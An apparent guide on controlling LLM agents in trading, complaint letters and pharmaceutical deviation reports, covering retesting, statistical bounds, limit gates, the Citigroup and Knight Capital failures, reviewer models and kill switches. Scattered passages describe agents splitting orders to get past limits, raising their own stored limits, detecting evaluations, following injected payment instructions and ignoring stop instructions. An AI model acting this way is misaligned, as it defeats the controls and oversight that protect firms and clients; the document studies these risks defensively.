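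The schedule has slipped. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting on data and AI, give early 2027 for publication. Until then, a plant that builds a language model into critical work runs the risk that the exclusion will remain in the final text.

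### Why the same prompt can give different outputs

A language model's output for the same prompt varies partly by design, because the software picks each fragment of text with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable fragment, so the same prompt should always give the same output.

Even when a model is set to always choose the most probable next fragment of text, the same input often produces different outputs because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then does the same again and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up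 to 1,010. A model does billions of such additions, and their order can change with the number of customers' requests the supplier processes together. When two fragments are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and all the later text builds on that choice.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent a large open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. When the researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 responses were identical,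 although the model ran more slowly. A firm can therefore remove this source of variation if it runs its own model, but depends on its supplier to do so if it rents one.

In *LLM Output Drift* (2025), Raffi Khatchadourian and Rolando Franco tested language models on financial tasks such as answering questions from company filings and writing database queries. At temperature zero, two small models were fully consistent, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B was only 12.5% consistent. With 16 runs per condition, the true figure for GPT-OSS-120B could be anywhere from about 4% to 36%. The score also measures whether outputs match, but two letters can be worded differently and both be accurate. For an agent, the more useful measure is how often repeated runs lead to a different action.

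Small variations add up over a run. If an agent calls its model 12 times and each call has a 98% chance of leading to the usual next step, only about 78% of runs will follow the usual path throughout. Testing each case once can easily miss a fault that appears only in some runs. If a case goes wrong in one run out of ten, a single trial has a 90% chance of missing the fault, while 20 trials have about an 88% chance of revealing it.

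### What fixing the model version achieves

Many suppliers let customers request a particular dated version of a model instead of the latest one, so that an announced upgrade does not change the agent automatically. The firm can test the new version alongside the old one and switch when it is satisfied. It can also identify which model its test report covers. Without a fixed version, the firm may not know when to retest.

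A fixed version doesn't make the output deterministic, for the reasons above, and it may not stop the supplier from changing other parts of the service. Drapeau warns that suppliers can also change the hidden instructions they give a model, the filters around it and the infrastructure it runs on. Suppliers eventually retire old versions too, and the firm then has to retest on the supplier's schedule. A contract that promises notice of all such changes would help. So would running a few dozen standard cases every day, since an unexplained shift in the results could reveal an unannounced change. A firm can avoid changes imposed by a supplier by running an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, on its own servers, but then it must maintain the model itself.

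The model is also only one part of the agent. The firm's own staff can change the agent's behaviour by editing its instructions or connecting it to another database, and the material it reads changes every day.

### Which changes should trigger a new test

RTS 6 requires a new test after any substantial update but doesn't define one. ESMA has now defined it as any modification that may alter the behaviour, risk profile or compliance of an algorithm, trading system or strategy. It gives a non-exhaustive list of six kinds of change after which firms should consider retesting. ESMA wrote the list for trading algorithms in general, but it fits LLM agents quite well:

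| Change to the agent | ESMA's category | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates or replaces the model | External dependencies | Full retest before the switch |
| The agent gets a new tool | Execution behaviour or scope | Full retest if the tool can take actions; otherwise test the tasks that use it |
| Someone edits the prompt | Logic or decision rules | Standard set of cases after every edit; full retest if the edit changes what the agent should do |
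| The agent accumulates memory | Adaptive capabilities | Clear or freeze the memory; otherwise full retests on a schedule |
| The agent starts work on new securities, sites or types of client | Scope | Representative tests of the new group |
| Someone changes a limit or the kill switch | Risk controls | Test of the control itself |

A model update needs the fullest retest because it can change the agent's behaviour on every task. The new model may be better on average but still fail at something the old one did well, so a supplier's published test scores can't replace testing on the firm's own cases.

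A new tool adds the most risk when it lets the agent act. Giving the letter agent access to a calendar adds little risk, but if it can issue refunds, a mistake that would have led to a badly worded letter could lead to a wrong payment. Even a read-only tool can expose the agent to prompt injection if it brings in text from outsiders, so the firm should include some documents containing malicious instructions in the test.

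Prompt edits are the easiest changes to overlook, since anyone can make one in a minute and it doesn't look like programming. Yet adding "be proactive" to the trading agent's instructions could change how often it trades. A full retest after every small edit would be excessive, and firms would soon stop doing it, but an automated run of, say, 100 standard cases takes little enough effort to do each time. The firm should compare the results with those of the last fully tested version. If it compares each version only with the one before, ten edits that each make the agent slightly more aggressive could all pass. ESMA warns that a series of small changes can add up to a material one that nobody has tested.

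Memory is the hardest case because the agent's behaviour can change without anyone deciding to change it. Some agents store notes from earlier runs and read them in later ones. If the letter agent notes that a client "prefers not to hear about fees", it may omit fees from every later letter to that client. ESMA's example of an adaptive change is retraining or modifying a machine-learning component. Saving a note does neither, but it can have a similar effect on behaviour. Draft Annex 22 is ambiguous about memory. Under its glossary, a model is static if its parameters are fixed, which would allow memory. But its scope covers only models that do not adapt their performance during use by incorporating new data, which would seem to rule memory out. The safest design starts each run without memory. If the agent needs some, staff can keep it in a file that the agent can read but not edit, and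 treat each change to the file as they would a prompt edit.

Draft Annex 22 has stricter requirements for justification than ESMA's briefing. It would require a plant to document and evaluate any change to the model, the system or the surrounding process, and to fully justify any decision not to retest. ISPE considers this clause too prescriptive. For agents, though, requiring a reason for not testing is sensible, because the people making a change often misjudge what it will affect.

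### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a firm runs 300 independent trials of an agent and finds no failures. If the agent's true failure rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, *n* independent trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

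At a failure rate of 1%, an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would fail about 20 times a day. The true rate may be much lower, but passing all 300 trials isn't strong evidence that it is. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5% would pass them all about 22% of the time, and it would then fail about ten times a day in use.

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a firm needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Software can check whether 30,000 test orders stayed within their limits, but a person reviewing letters at three minutes each would need 15 hours for 300 letters and 1,500 hours, most of a working year, for 30,000. If one trial fails, the firm needs about 475 trials instead of 300 to keep the upper bound on the failure rate at 1%. If the firm fixes the fault, it can't count the earlier clean trials, because the repaired agent is a different version.

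Setting a separate bound for each type of work takes even more trials. If the letter agent handles complaints, fees, balances, transfers and account closures, 300 clean trials spread evenly over the five types give only 60 each, and the bound for each type is about 5%. A bound of 1% for every type takes 1,500 clean trials.

All these figures assume that the trials are independent, and agent trials often aren't, because testers tend to write a few scenarios and run each one many times. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios with ten runs each, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5. By a standard approximation, each group of ten runs is then equivalent to about 1.8 independent trials, so the whole test is equivalent to about 55, and the bound rises from 1% to more than 5%. Adding new scenarios is usually more useful than repeating existing ones, although some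 repetition is necessary to catch faults that appear only occasionally.

The trials must also resemble the real work. A trading agent tested on last year's news may use a model whose training data included what happened next, which makes its decisions look better than they are. Test tools rarely reproduce the delays, missing fields and contradictory records of real systems. The agent may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately. Someone who finds one email that makes the letter agent disclose private data can send it 1,000 times, so a 1% failure rate on ordinary emails is a poor measure of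 the danger.

The graders have to recognise failures too. If they miss half of them, 300 apparently clean trials support an upper bound of only about 2% on the failure rate. The faults they miss are likely to be plausible ones, such as a report that omits a temperature reading. Planting known errors in the test material shows roughly what share the graders catch.

A cautious release can provide trials closer to the real work. If the trading agent takes 2,000 actions a day under the tight limits that RTS 6 requires at first, it completes 30,000 in 15 trading days. These actions count as evidence only if the firm checks them, and three calm weeks won't show how the agent behaves in a crash. The count also restarts after each material change, so a firm that makes one every two weeks will never collect enough clean trials to support a bound of 1 in 10,000.

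## Setting limits the agent cannot exceed

Even a well-tested agent will sometimes fail, so a firm also has to limit how much harm one failure can do. For trading, the Market Access Rule and RTS 6 require software to enforce such limits, and a person's approval cannot replace that software. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the broker must use automated controls for any order that an electronic system helps to execute, even if a trader typed the order in.

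Gates in the host program can enforce an LLM agent's limits. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates that receive the tool's name, the details of the call and the current state of the firm's records, and return either "allow" or "reject". They contain no language model and can't change any records. When a gate rejects a call, the tool doesn't run, and the model receives the reason instead of a result.

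### The pre-trade controls

The broadest control is a credit or capital threshold, which caps the amount a customer or the broker itself can have at risk. Under the Market Access Rule, a broker must set one for each customer and one for its own trading, and must reject any order that would exceed the threshold. The SEC expects brokers to count orders when they send them rather than when they execute, because a fast program can send many orders before the first one fills. Some strategies cancel most of their orders, so a broker may count unfilled orders at less than full value if a reasonable risk model supports the discount.

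The example trading agent has $8,000 in cash in a $50,000 account, but its owner wants to keep about a fifth of the account, or $10,000, in cash. A gate could block every purchase until sales bring the cash back above $10,000. Robinhood's separate accounts set a cruder limit, since an agent can't spend money that the customer hasn't put in its account.

Price collars block orders at prices too far from the market. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, the UK's version of the relevant chapter of RTS 6, requires them for single orders and over a period of time. The SEC gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2.00 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000.00. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a cap on value would treat them alike, and only a comparison with the market price reveals the mistake. A gate on the trading agent might refuse any price more than 5% from the last trade.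 The gate must look up the last trade price itself, because the agent's figure may be wrong. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of inspection findings and good practice, suggests having a backup reference price, such as the previous day's close, in case the first is missing.

RTS 6 also requires a maximum value and a maximum volume for each order. Firms need both because an order worth only $5,000 can buy 25,000 shares at 20 cents each, which could exceed a day's trading in a thinly traded company. FINRA suggests comparing an order's size with the stock's average daily volume.

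Message limits restrict how often a firm can place, change or cancel orders. An agent also sends messages inside the firm, to its model and its tools, and the host program can limit those too. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a gateway that limits the number of calls, the time each one takes and the size of each result. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) tests caps of 10, 15 or 30 total tool calls, depending on how strict the setting is. It also describes a cutoff that stops the agent once its running cost passes a limit, though the call that crosses the limit still goes through. Limits on model spending generally have this weakness, because the host program can calculate the exact cost of a call only after the call ends. The value of an order is easier to limit in advance, since the gate can multiply price by quantity before sending the order.

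The last control limits repeated execution. RTS 6 requires a trading system to switch itself off after a strategy has run a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. A fixed program repeats itself exactly, but an LLM agent stuck in a loop might sell 60 shares, then 58, then 61. A gate that counts only identical calls would miss this, so the gate should count all sales of the same stock together.

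ESMA expects firms to apply the price, value, volume, message and repetition controls to every instrument they trade by algorithm, or to justify any omission in the annual self-assessment. No similar list exists for other kinds of agent, but most of the controls have a plausible equivalent. The figures below are illustrative.

| Trading control | Gate for the letter agent | Gate for the deviation agent |
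|---|---|---|
| Credit or capital threshold | At most 250 letters a day across all runs | At most 20 drafts awaiting review |
| Price collar | Every dollar amount must match the client's file | Every temperature and time must match the equipment log |
| Maximum value and volume | One recipient, who must be a client; no attachments from outside an approved list | One batch per report; no changes to the batch record itself |
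| Message limit | At most 15 tool calls per letter | At most 30 tool calls per report |
| Limit on repeated execution | Stop after three letters to one client in a day | Stop after five rewrites of one report |

Under SEC staff guidance, a broker should be able to show why it chose a threshold and how that threshold meaningfully limits its exposure. ESMA also asks firms to consider, when setting controls, whether a trading signal comes from a deterministic or non-deterministic source. An agent can produce an order unlike anything in its test results, so a firm has good reason to set limits close to the agent's normal activity and relax them only when it has evidence that they are blocking legitimate work.

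### Who can change a limit

The Market Access Rule requires the broker to have "direct and exclusive control" of its pre-trade controls. In practice, the broker's own staff must be able to monitor the controls in real time, and nobody else may have the power to adjust them. Otherwise, the SEC reasoned, customers would in effect police themselves. A broker can buy the software from another company, or let that company host it, but the supplier must be independent of the customer. A supplier that has a material business relationship with the customer may not count as independent, even if the two have no common owner.

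Customers can still add tighter limits. If a customer tells an agent never to spend more than $1,000, the instruction may be useful, but the broker can't count it as one of its own controls. The same is true of safeguards that an outside developer builds into an agent, because the broker can't adjust them and the developer works for the customer.

For a firm that runs its own agent, the equivalent rule is that the agent must not be able to change its own limits. Many agents can edit files and run commands, so an agent trying to finish a task might raise a limit stored in a file that its login can edit. The gate's settings should therefore be under a separate login. The firm can let the agent ask a person for a higher limit, but any increase should expire automatically. FINRA has found that some brokers raised thresholds during the day without recording a reason or making sure the thresholds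 returned to their original values.

A firm should also check that its gates are switched on. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company's gateway for its staff's use of AI models. The gateway makes every spending rule active by default because "a cap someone forgot to enable silently does nothing", but a separate setting determines whether an active rule can block anything. The surest check is to send an order that exceeds the limit through the whole chain in a test environment and confirm that the gate refuses it.

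### Hard and soft blocks

A hard block stops an action outright, while a soft block warns a person, who can let the action through. ESMA reads RTS 6 as requiring hard blocks and strongly recommends soft blocks at lower thresholds. A trader must not be able to override a hard block, even with a colleague's consent, or get around it by splitting the order. RTS 6 lets a firm send a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has checked it and a designated person has authorised it.

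ESMA recommends that soft blocks require some effort to override, such as retyping the order's details. It also wants repeated soft blocks to alert the staff who monitor trading.

Agent software has begun to include the same distinction. *Agentao* (2026), a system for running LLM agents, answers each tool call with "allow", "prompt" or "deny", where "prompt" asks a person to confirm. It applies its strictest safety checks before the ordinary rules, so a broad permission can't override them.

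A soft block works only if the warning goes to a person, but some agent systems warn the model instead. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes both hard limits that the host program enforces between actions and prompts that tell an agent how much of its budget remains so that it can adjust its behaviour. These prompts can reduce waste, but a model can ignore or misread them, so a firm shouldn't count them as controls.

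### Citigroup's trading error

In May 2022, a typing mistake at Citigroup's London brokerage got past both hard and soft blocks and led to $1.4 billion of unintended share sales. In 2024, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in financial markets, fined the firm £27.8 million, and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of large financial firms, fined it £33.9 million.

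The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares on the morning of 2 May. The trader typed 58 million into the order screen's field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the value of the sale. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The trader checked one figure on the screen, which should have shown the true value. But a data feed was down, so the system multiplied the number of units by −1 instead of by the price and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see.

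A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks and 646 were soft warnings. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without reading the full list. The hard blocks stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. A final window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Later controls rejected or suspended most of these orders, but $1.4 billion of sales went through before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest 14 minutes later. An index of European shares fell just over 4% during the incident, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

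The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, and the FCA concluded that the same block in London would have stopped the whole basket. London had a hard block on each order, but its $2 billion limit was about 12,000 times the average order in the basket the trader meant to create. Citigroup later cut that limit to $250 million.

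The basket's total also had a soft block, set at $100 million. It triggered, but because of the missing data it displayed only a message that the system could not find the total. The warning about the largest mistake was therefore one uninformative line among 711. An agent's gate can fail similarly. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* let a call through if they break down, which avoids blocking legitimate work in a customer-service test. A trading agent's gate should refuse any order whose value it can't calculate.

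Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed the change for two years. The PRA also criticised the firm for testing each system separately, without following an order from one system to the next.

Soft blocks fail when people get used to overriding them, and agents could make this worse by producing more actions for people to approve. A supervisor who sees 200 draft letters and an "approve all" button is in a similar position to the Citigroup trader. A better screen would put the total and the most serious warning first and make the supervisor type the total before continuing. The firm could also hard-block any action that triggers a large number of soft warnings, since an order that triggers 646 of them is almost certainly a mistake,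 whatever the individual warnings are.

### When small orders add up

Suppose the only limit on the trading agent is a cap of $5,000 per order. The agent misreads a news story and places twelve orders of $4,900 in a few minutes, some to sell one stock and some to buy another. Every order passes, but together they total $58,800, more than the account is worth.

A second gate limits the total to $15,000 over any ten minutes. The first three orders bring the total to $14,700. The fourth would raise it to $19,600, so the gate blocks it and any of the other eight that follow within the same ten minutes.

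An LLM agent can split orders in this way without intending to evade the limit. If its instructions call for a $20,000 sale, the gate refuses the order and returns the message "maximum order value is $5,000". The model may treat this like any other error and try several smaller orders. A conventional trading program splits orders only if someone programmed it to. Limits on totals are therefore even more important for LLM agents, and the gate's message should state that splitting the order is not allowed.

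The details of the second gate matter:

- It should use a rolling window. If the count restarts on the clock every ten minutes, the agent can place $14,700 of orders at 10:09 and another $14,700 at 10:10.
- It should add each order to the total before sending it. Otherwise, two orders that arrive together can both pass because neither is in the total yet. RTS 6 requires firms to count orders immediately, and the gateway in *Bounded Autonomy* records each call before making it.
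- It should count unfilled orders. An agent could otherwise place twelve orders at prices the market hasn't reached, and they could all execute at once when it does.
- It should keep one total for the account. If each new run starts from zero, the agent gets another $15,000 whenever the host program restarts it. FINRA has criticised brokers for relying on several separate control systems without considering them together.

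The firm needs a daily limit as well as a ten-minute one, perhaps $20,000 for this account. A US trading day contains 39 ten-minute periods, so an agent that placed three orders in each would trade about $573,000 a day.

ESMA has a similar rule for conventional programs that split a large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. The firm must apply its limits to both and check that the running total of the child orders doesn't exceed the parent. An LLM agent might not create a parent order at all, since the overall aim might exist only as a sentence in its instructions. The firm could make the agent state its plan first, for example to sell up to $12,000 of one share today, and then limit the total of its later orders to that figure.

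### Testing gates on trading agents

In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured how such gates affect the behaviour of LLM agents. They ran 1,680 simulated trading sessions, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. In each session the model made one decision a minute for 12 minutes. Its task was either to buy 40 lots (units of trading) of a share cheaply or to act as a market maker, offering to buy and sell at the same time and profiting from the difference between the two prices.

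The researchers compared sessions with and without these gates. One set checked each order's size, limited the number of prices at which the agent could have orders waiting, and refused any order that would trade against one of the agent's own. A stricter version also capped the total quantity waiting on each side of the market. Separate software raised an alert when it detected any of four suspicious patterns in the orders.

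Every alert was for a self-match, in which the agent traded with itself. Self-matches can mislead other traders by making a market look busier than it is, though here the models were only carrying out ordinary tasks. Without the gates, Sonnet matched its own orders in 10 of 30 market-making sessions and Haiku in 3 of 240. With the gates, neither model did so in any session.

The gates also made Sonnet a less effective market maker. Its two-sided fills, measured as the smaller of the quantities it bought and sold, fell by about 15%. The cap on total quantity caused only 9 of the 89 refusals. The limit on the number of prices caused 63, because Sonnet tended to offer several prices at once, and the ban on self-matching caused 16. The firm could therefore recover some of the lost business by reconsidering the limit on prices while keeping the cap on total quantity.

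The researchers also tried adding one sentence about proper conduct to the instructions. Without the gates, Sonnet then matched its own orders in 2 of 30 sessions, down from 10 of 30, with no detectable loss of fills. Haiku rarely matched its own orders anyway, and the reminder brought it no detectable benefit while reducing its fills by 2.8 lots a session, from a little over 13. A reminder can therefore help one model and only make another trade less, and it didn't eliminate the problem even in Sonnet.

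Zero alerts with the gates on is weak evidence that the agent complies with the law. The gates refuse every order that would produce a self-match, so the detection software has none to find. The result confirms that the gates work, but the model may still try to place such orders, as Sonnet's 16 refused orders show. The other three patterns never appeared, but the researchers note that their four patterns are not a complete legal test and don't measure intent. The number of sessions is also small. Even if Sonnet's 60 market-making sessions without the gates were fully independent, a pattern that appeared in none of them could still have a true rate of up to about 5%.

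A firm learns more from the orders its controls block than from the remaining alerts. ESMA expects firms to record how often each control triggers and to use the figures when they revise their limits. A sudden rise in blocked orders could be the first sign that a new model version or an edited prompt has changed the agent's behaviour.

### When the harm is in the meaning

Gates like these can't check what a letter means. The sentence "Your fund has never had a losing year" contains no dollar amount to compare with the client's file, but it could mislead a client about the risk. The letter agent could also state each fee correctly but still imply that the client has no right to complain.

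A gate can catch some of the deviation agent's omissions by checking its report against the equipment log and rejecting the report if any reading outside the permitted range is missing. But the agent might include the high temperature and wrongly attribute it to a faulty sensor, which the gate can't detect by comparing numbers.

The most reliable remedy is to give the agent less freedom to write. The broker could have staff approve a set of paragraphs about fees, transfers and account closures, and let the letter agent choose among them and fill in the figures. A gate can then check that every paragraph comes from the approved set. The agent might still choose the wrong paragraph, but it can't invent a promise. But an unusual complaint will have no suitable paragraph, so it must go to an employee. For text that the agent has to write itself, firms can use formal rules or a second model.

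### Formal rules and theorem provers

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes checking each of an agent's actions with a theorem prover, software that accepts a statement only if it follows logically from given rules. In this design, called the Lean-Agent Protocol, compliance staff write policies in English, such as "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." An AI system called Aristotle translates them into Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. When the agent proposes a trade, the host program turns it into a mathematical statement that the trade satisfies every rule. The trade goes ahead only if Lean can prove the statement.

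Lean checks proofs very reliably, but most of the paper's claims about trading are based on the design rather than on tests of it. The figure of 5 microseconds per check, for example, comes from Amazon's work on Cedar, a language for access permissions. The claim that the design satisfies the Market Access Rule also rests on argument, and part of that argument is wrong. Rashie writes that a second language model could never satisfy the rule, because a filter that stops 99.9% of bad trades can't guarantee compliance and so fails the "exclusive control" test. But that test concerns who can adjust the controls. The controls must be "reasonably designed" to prevent bad orders, which is a lower standard than certainty.

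Rashie acknowledges that the translation from English is the weakest part of the design. Lean can prove that a trade satisfies the formal rule, but not that the formal rule matches what the compliance staff meant. For example, "available daily capital" might or might not include borrowed money and might refer to the morning's figure or the current one, but Lean will enforce whichever reading the translation contains.

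Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured translation errors in a simpler system. They used a language model to turn written customer-service policies into rules that gate an agent's tool calls. Automatic checks found structural defects in 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. One policy required the agent to identify a customer before doing anything else. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two tools that identify customers. A larger, leading model made some of the same kinds of mistake.

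Once the software had repaired or removed the faulty rules, the gates reduced the share of the agent's record-changing calls that broke policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The system needed no theorem prover, because Yu and colleagues found the defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs, and by replaying the rules over records of earlier runs to see whether they blocked legitimate work. In one replay, a rule refused 95.9% of the calls an agent had made while completing its tasks correctly.

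A broker with a few numerical limits would gain little from a prover, since ordinary software can compare $4,900 with $5,000. A prover could be more useful to a firm that needs to know whether any of its hundreds of interacting rules conflict. Neither approach can interpret a letter's wording. To check whether a letter promises a return, another language model would almost certainly have to read it first and record "yes" or "no", and the proof would be only as reliable as that reading. Yu and colleagues exclude rules about what an agent may say from their system.

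A gate can allow an unwanted action even when the action has a clear format. In a simulated bank, attackers planted instructions in the material that the agent read. The gates stopped every payment to the attackers' account in 288 trials, but in eight of them the agent made the planted payment to someone the customer had paid before. The policy allowed payments to known recipients, and the gates could not tell that the customer didn't want these payments.

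### A second model as reviewer

A second language model can judge what a letter means, but it will sometimes be wrong, so it is unsuitable for enforcing a numerical limit. It could still help check letters, where the alternatives are to have a person read all 200 a day or to send them unread.

Suppose that 1% of the letters contain a serious error, and that the reviewer catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the good ones. It would flag about eight letters a day, which an employee could read in under 25 minutes, compared with ten hours for all 200. About one bad letter would still go out every five working days. That might be tolerable if the error were a confusing sentence about fees, but not if it were a false promise about returns.

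The 90% figure is also the hardest to establish. If the reviewer and the agent use the same model, they may make the same mistakes, so the reviewer could catch errors that testers invent but miss those the agent tends to make. The broker should plant errors in the agent's drafts, include real mistakes from earlier letters, and repeat the test whenever either model changes. Yu and colleagues report that an earlier system with a language model as its reviewer worked less well after its developers substituted a different model. In Yu and colleagues' version of that system, the reviewer made simulated conversations take 74% longer on average. That delay would rule out such a reviewer for some trading, but it hardly matters for a letter.

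Prompt injection can also affect the reviewer, because hidden instructions in a client's email could mislead both models if both read it. The broker can reduce this risk by showing the reviewer only the draft and the account data, but then the reviewer can't judge whether the draft answers the client's complaint.

The broker should let the reviewer hold a letter for an employee to read, which is a soft block, but not release a letter that a gate has refused. The reviewer might then delay a good letter or miss a bad one by mistake, but its mistakes can't weaken the other controls.

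## Stopping an agent

An agent can stay within every limit and still do harm, for example by giving every client the same false information about fees. Once someone notices, the firm has to stop the agent and deal with whatever it has left pending. The EU's trading rules require a kill switch, but Part 11 and the SEC's record-keeping rules don't. A firm that runs the deviation agent or the letter agent therefore has to design its own, and the trading rules are a good place to start.

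### What the trading rules require

Article 12 of RTS 6, which *Resilience of Trading Systems* reproduces, requires a kill switch that can cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders. To cancel only some of them, the firm must be able to trace each order to its source. If it ran ten agents under one identifier, it couldn't cancel a faulty agent's orders without also cancelling the other nine agents' orders.

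CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a help page for commercial trading software, describes a screen built for this rule. Staff can cancel waiting orders by customer, account, trader, security or algorithm, and can limit the cancellation to buy or sell orders. They must confirm the cancellation before it takes effect.

Cancelling orders doesn't stop the program that sent them. Article 14 therefore requires the firm to have documented arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and for managing any remaining orders and positions. The firm also needs a policy on using the kill switch, and it must review and test all these arrangements every year.

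Under Article 16, the trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor its trading in real time, and so must a risk function that doesn't report to that trader. ESMA doesn't consider the head of a trading desk independent of the desk's traders, and it doesn't think an IT department has the power to challenge them. The monitoring systems must generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", with no fixed deadline. ESMA expects the response to vary with the problem, from stopping one algorithm in one security to using the kill switch.

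If a firm's systems fail, it can ask the trading venue for help. FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the companion rule for venues, requires them to have their own kill switch, which they can use when a member firm is technically unable to delete its orders.

The US Market Access Rule has no equivalent of Article 12. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* suggests that firms have a way to disable an algorithm or its supporting platform quickly, "with a minimal number of steps". FINRA warns that following its suggestions may not be enough to meet a firm's obligations. A US broker without a plan for stopping its systems can still break the Market Access Rule, as Knight Capital did.

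### Knight Capital

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how one of the largest US brokers lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software installation. In late July 2012, Knight was installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, the system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, when a technician missed one server. Nobody noticed, and Knight didn't require a second person to check the installation.

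The missed server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded so that it could stop when a customer's order was complete. Knight moved that counter to another part of the software in 2005 and didn't retest Power Peg. When the new type of order reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg started up and kept sending orders without registering that it had finished.

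Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring software didn't display the limit, raise an alarm or block orders. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where this one came from.

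Knight's technology team then looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse because those servers still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders now activated it there too.

In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of others. Its loss on these positions averaged about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

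Cancelling unexecuted orders would probably have helped Knight only a little, because so many of its orders had already executed. It needed to disconnect the router. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit, but the router had no similar safeguard.

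Staff who run an LLM agent will be even more tempted to repair it while it is running, because editing a prompt takes a minute. But a hurried edit, like Knight's, is an untested change to a system that is already misbehaving. It is safer to stop the agent first and look for the cause afterwards.

### What a stop has to do

Disconnecting one router would have been enough at Knight. An LLM agent may have work in progress in several places, so its stop has to do more:

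- End the run. The host program must stop calling the model and discard any tool call that it hasn't yet carried out.
- Revoke the agent's credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and access tokens that it uses to enter other systems. Otherwise, any process that the stop missed can keep working. Some tokens remain valid until they expire, so it helps to issue ones that last minutes instead of days.
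- Cancel queued actions, such as orders waiting at a venue or letters in an outbox.
- Reach sub-agents and scheduled jobs. Some agents start other agents to do part of a task, or schedule work for later. If the trading agent has scheduled a portfolio check for 3:30 pm, ending its current run at 2 pm won't prevent the check. The host program should keep a list of everything each agent has started, so that the stop can reach all of it.
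- Leave half-finished work in a safe state.

The last of these depends on the task. If the firm stops the deviation agent while it is revising a report, the report could have a new description of the event but the old seriousness rating. The plant can prevent this by having the software save a revision only when it is complete. If the letter agent stops after sending a letter but before recording that it did so, it may send the letter again when it restarts. The broker can give each letter a unique number and have the mail system refuse any number it has already processed.

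Stopping a trading agent can leave a firm exposed to losses. For example, an agent might short one stock (sell borrowed shares) and buy another as a hedge. If it is stopped between the two trades, the firm has a short position with no hedge. Article 14 requires a plan for the positions that remain because someone has to know about them and have the authority to close them.

The firm should first make the agent's gate refuse all new actions, then cancel any pending actions, and only then end the run and revoke the credentials. If staff cancel orders while the agent can still place new ones, the model may treat the cancellations as an error and place the orders again. Staff should cancel orders through a separate login, because revoking the agent's login could also remove the means of cancelling its orders.

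### Three ways to stop an agent

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop. It can then, for example, complete a report or list what it hasn't done. But the model receives the instruction only when the host program next calls it, which could be after a long search or a batch of orders. It may also misread the instruction or give more weight to an earlier one, such as "do not stop until every client has a reply".

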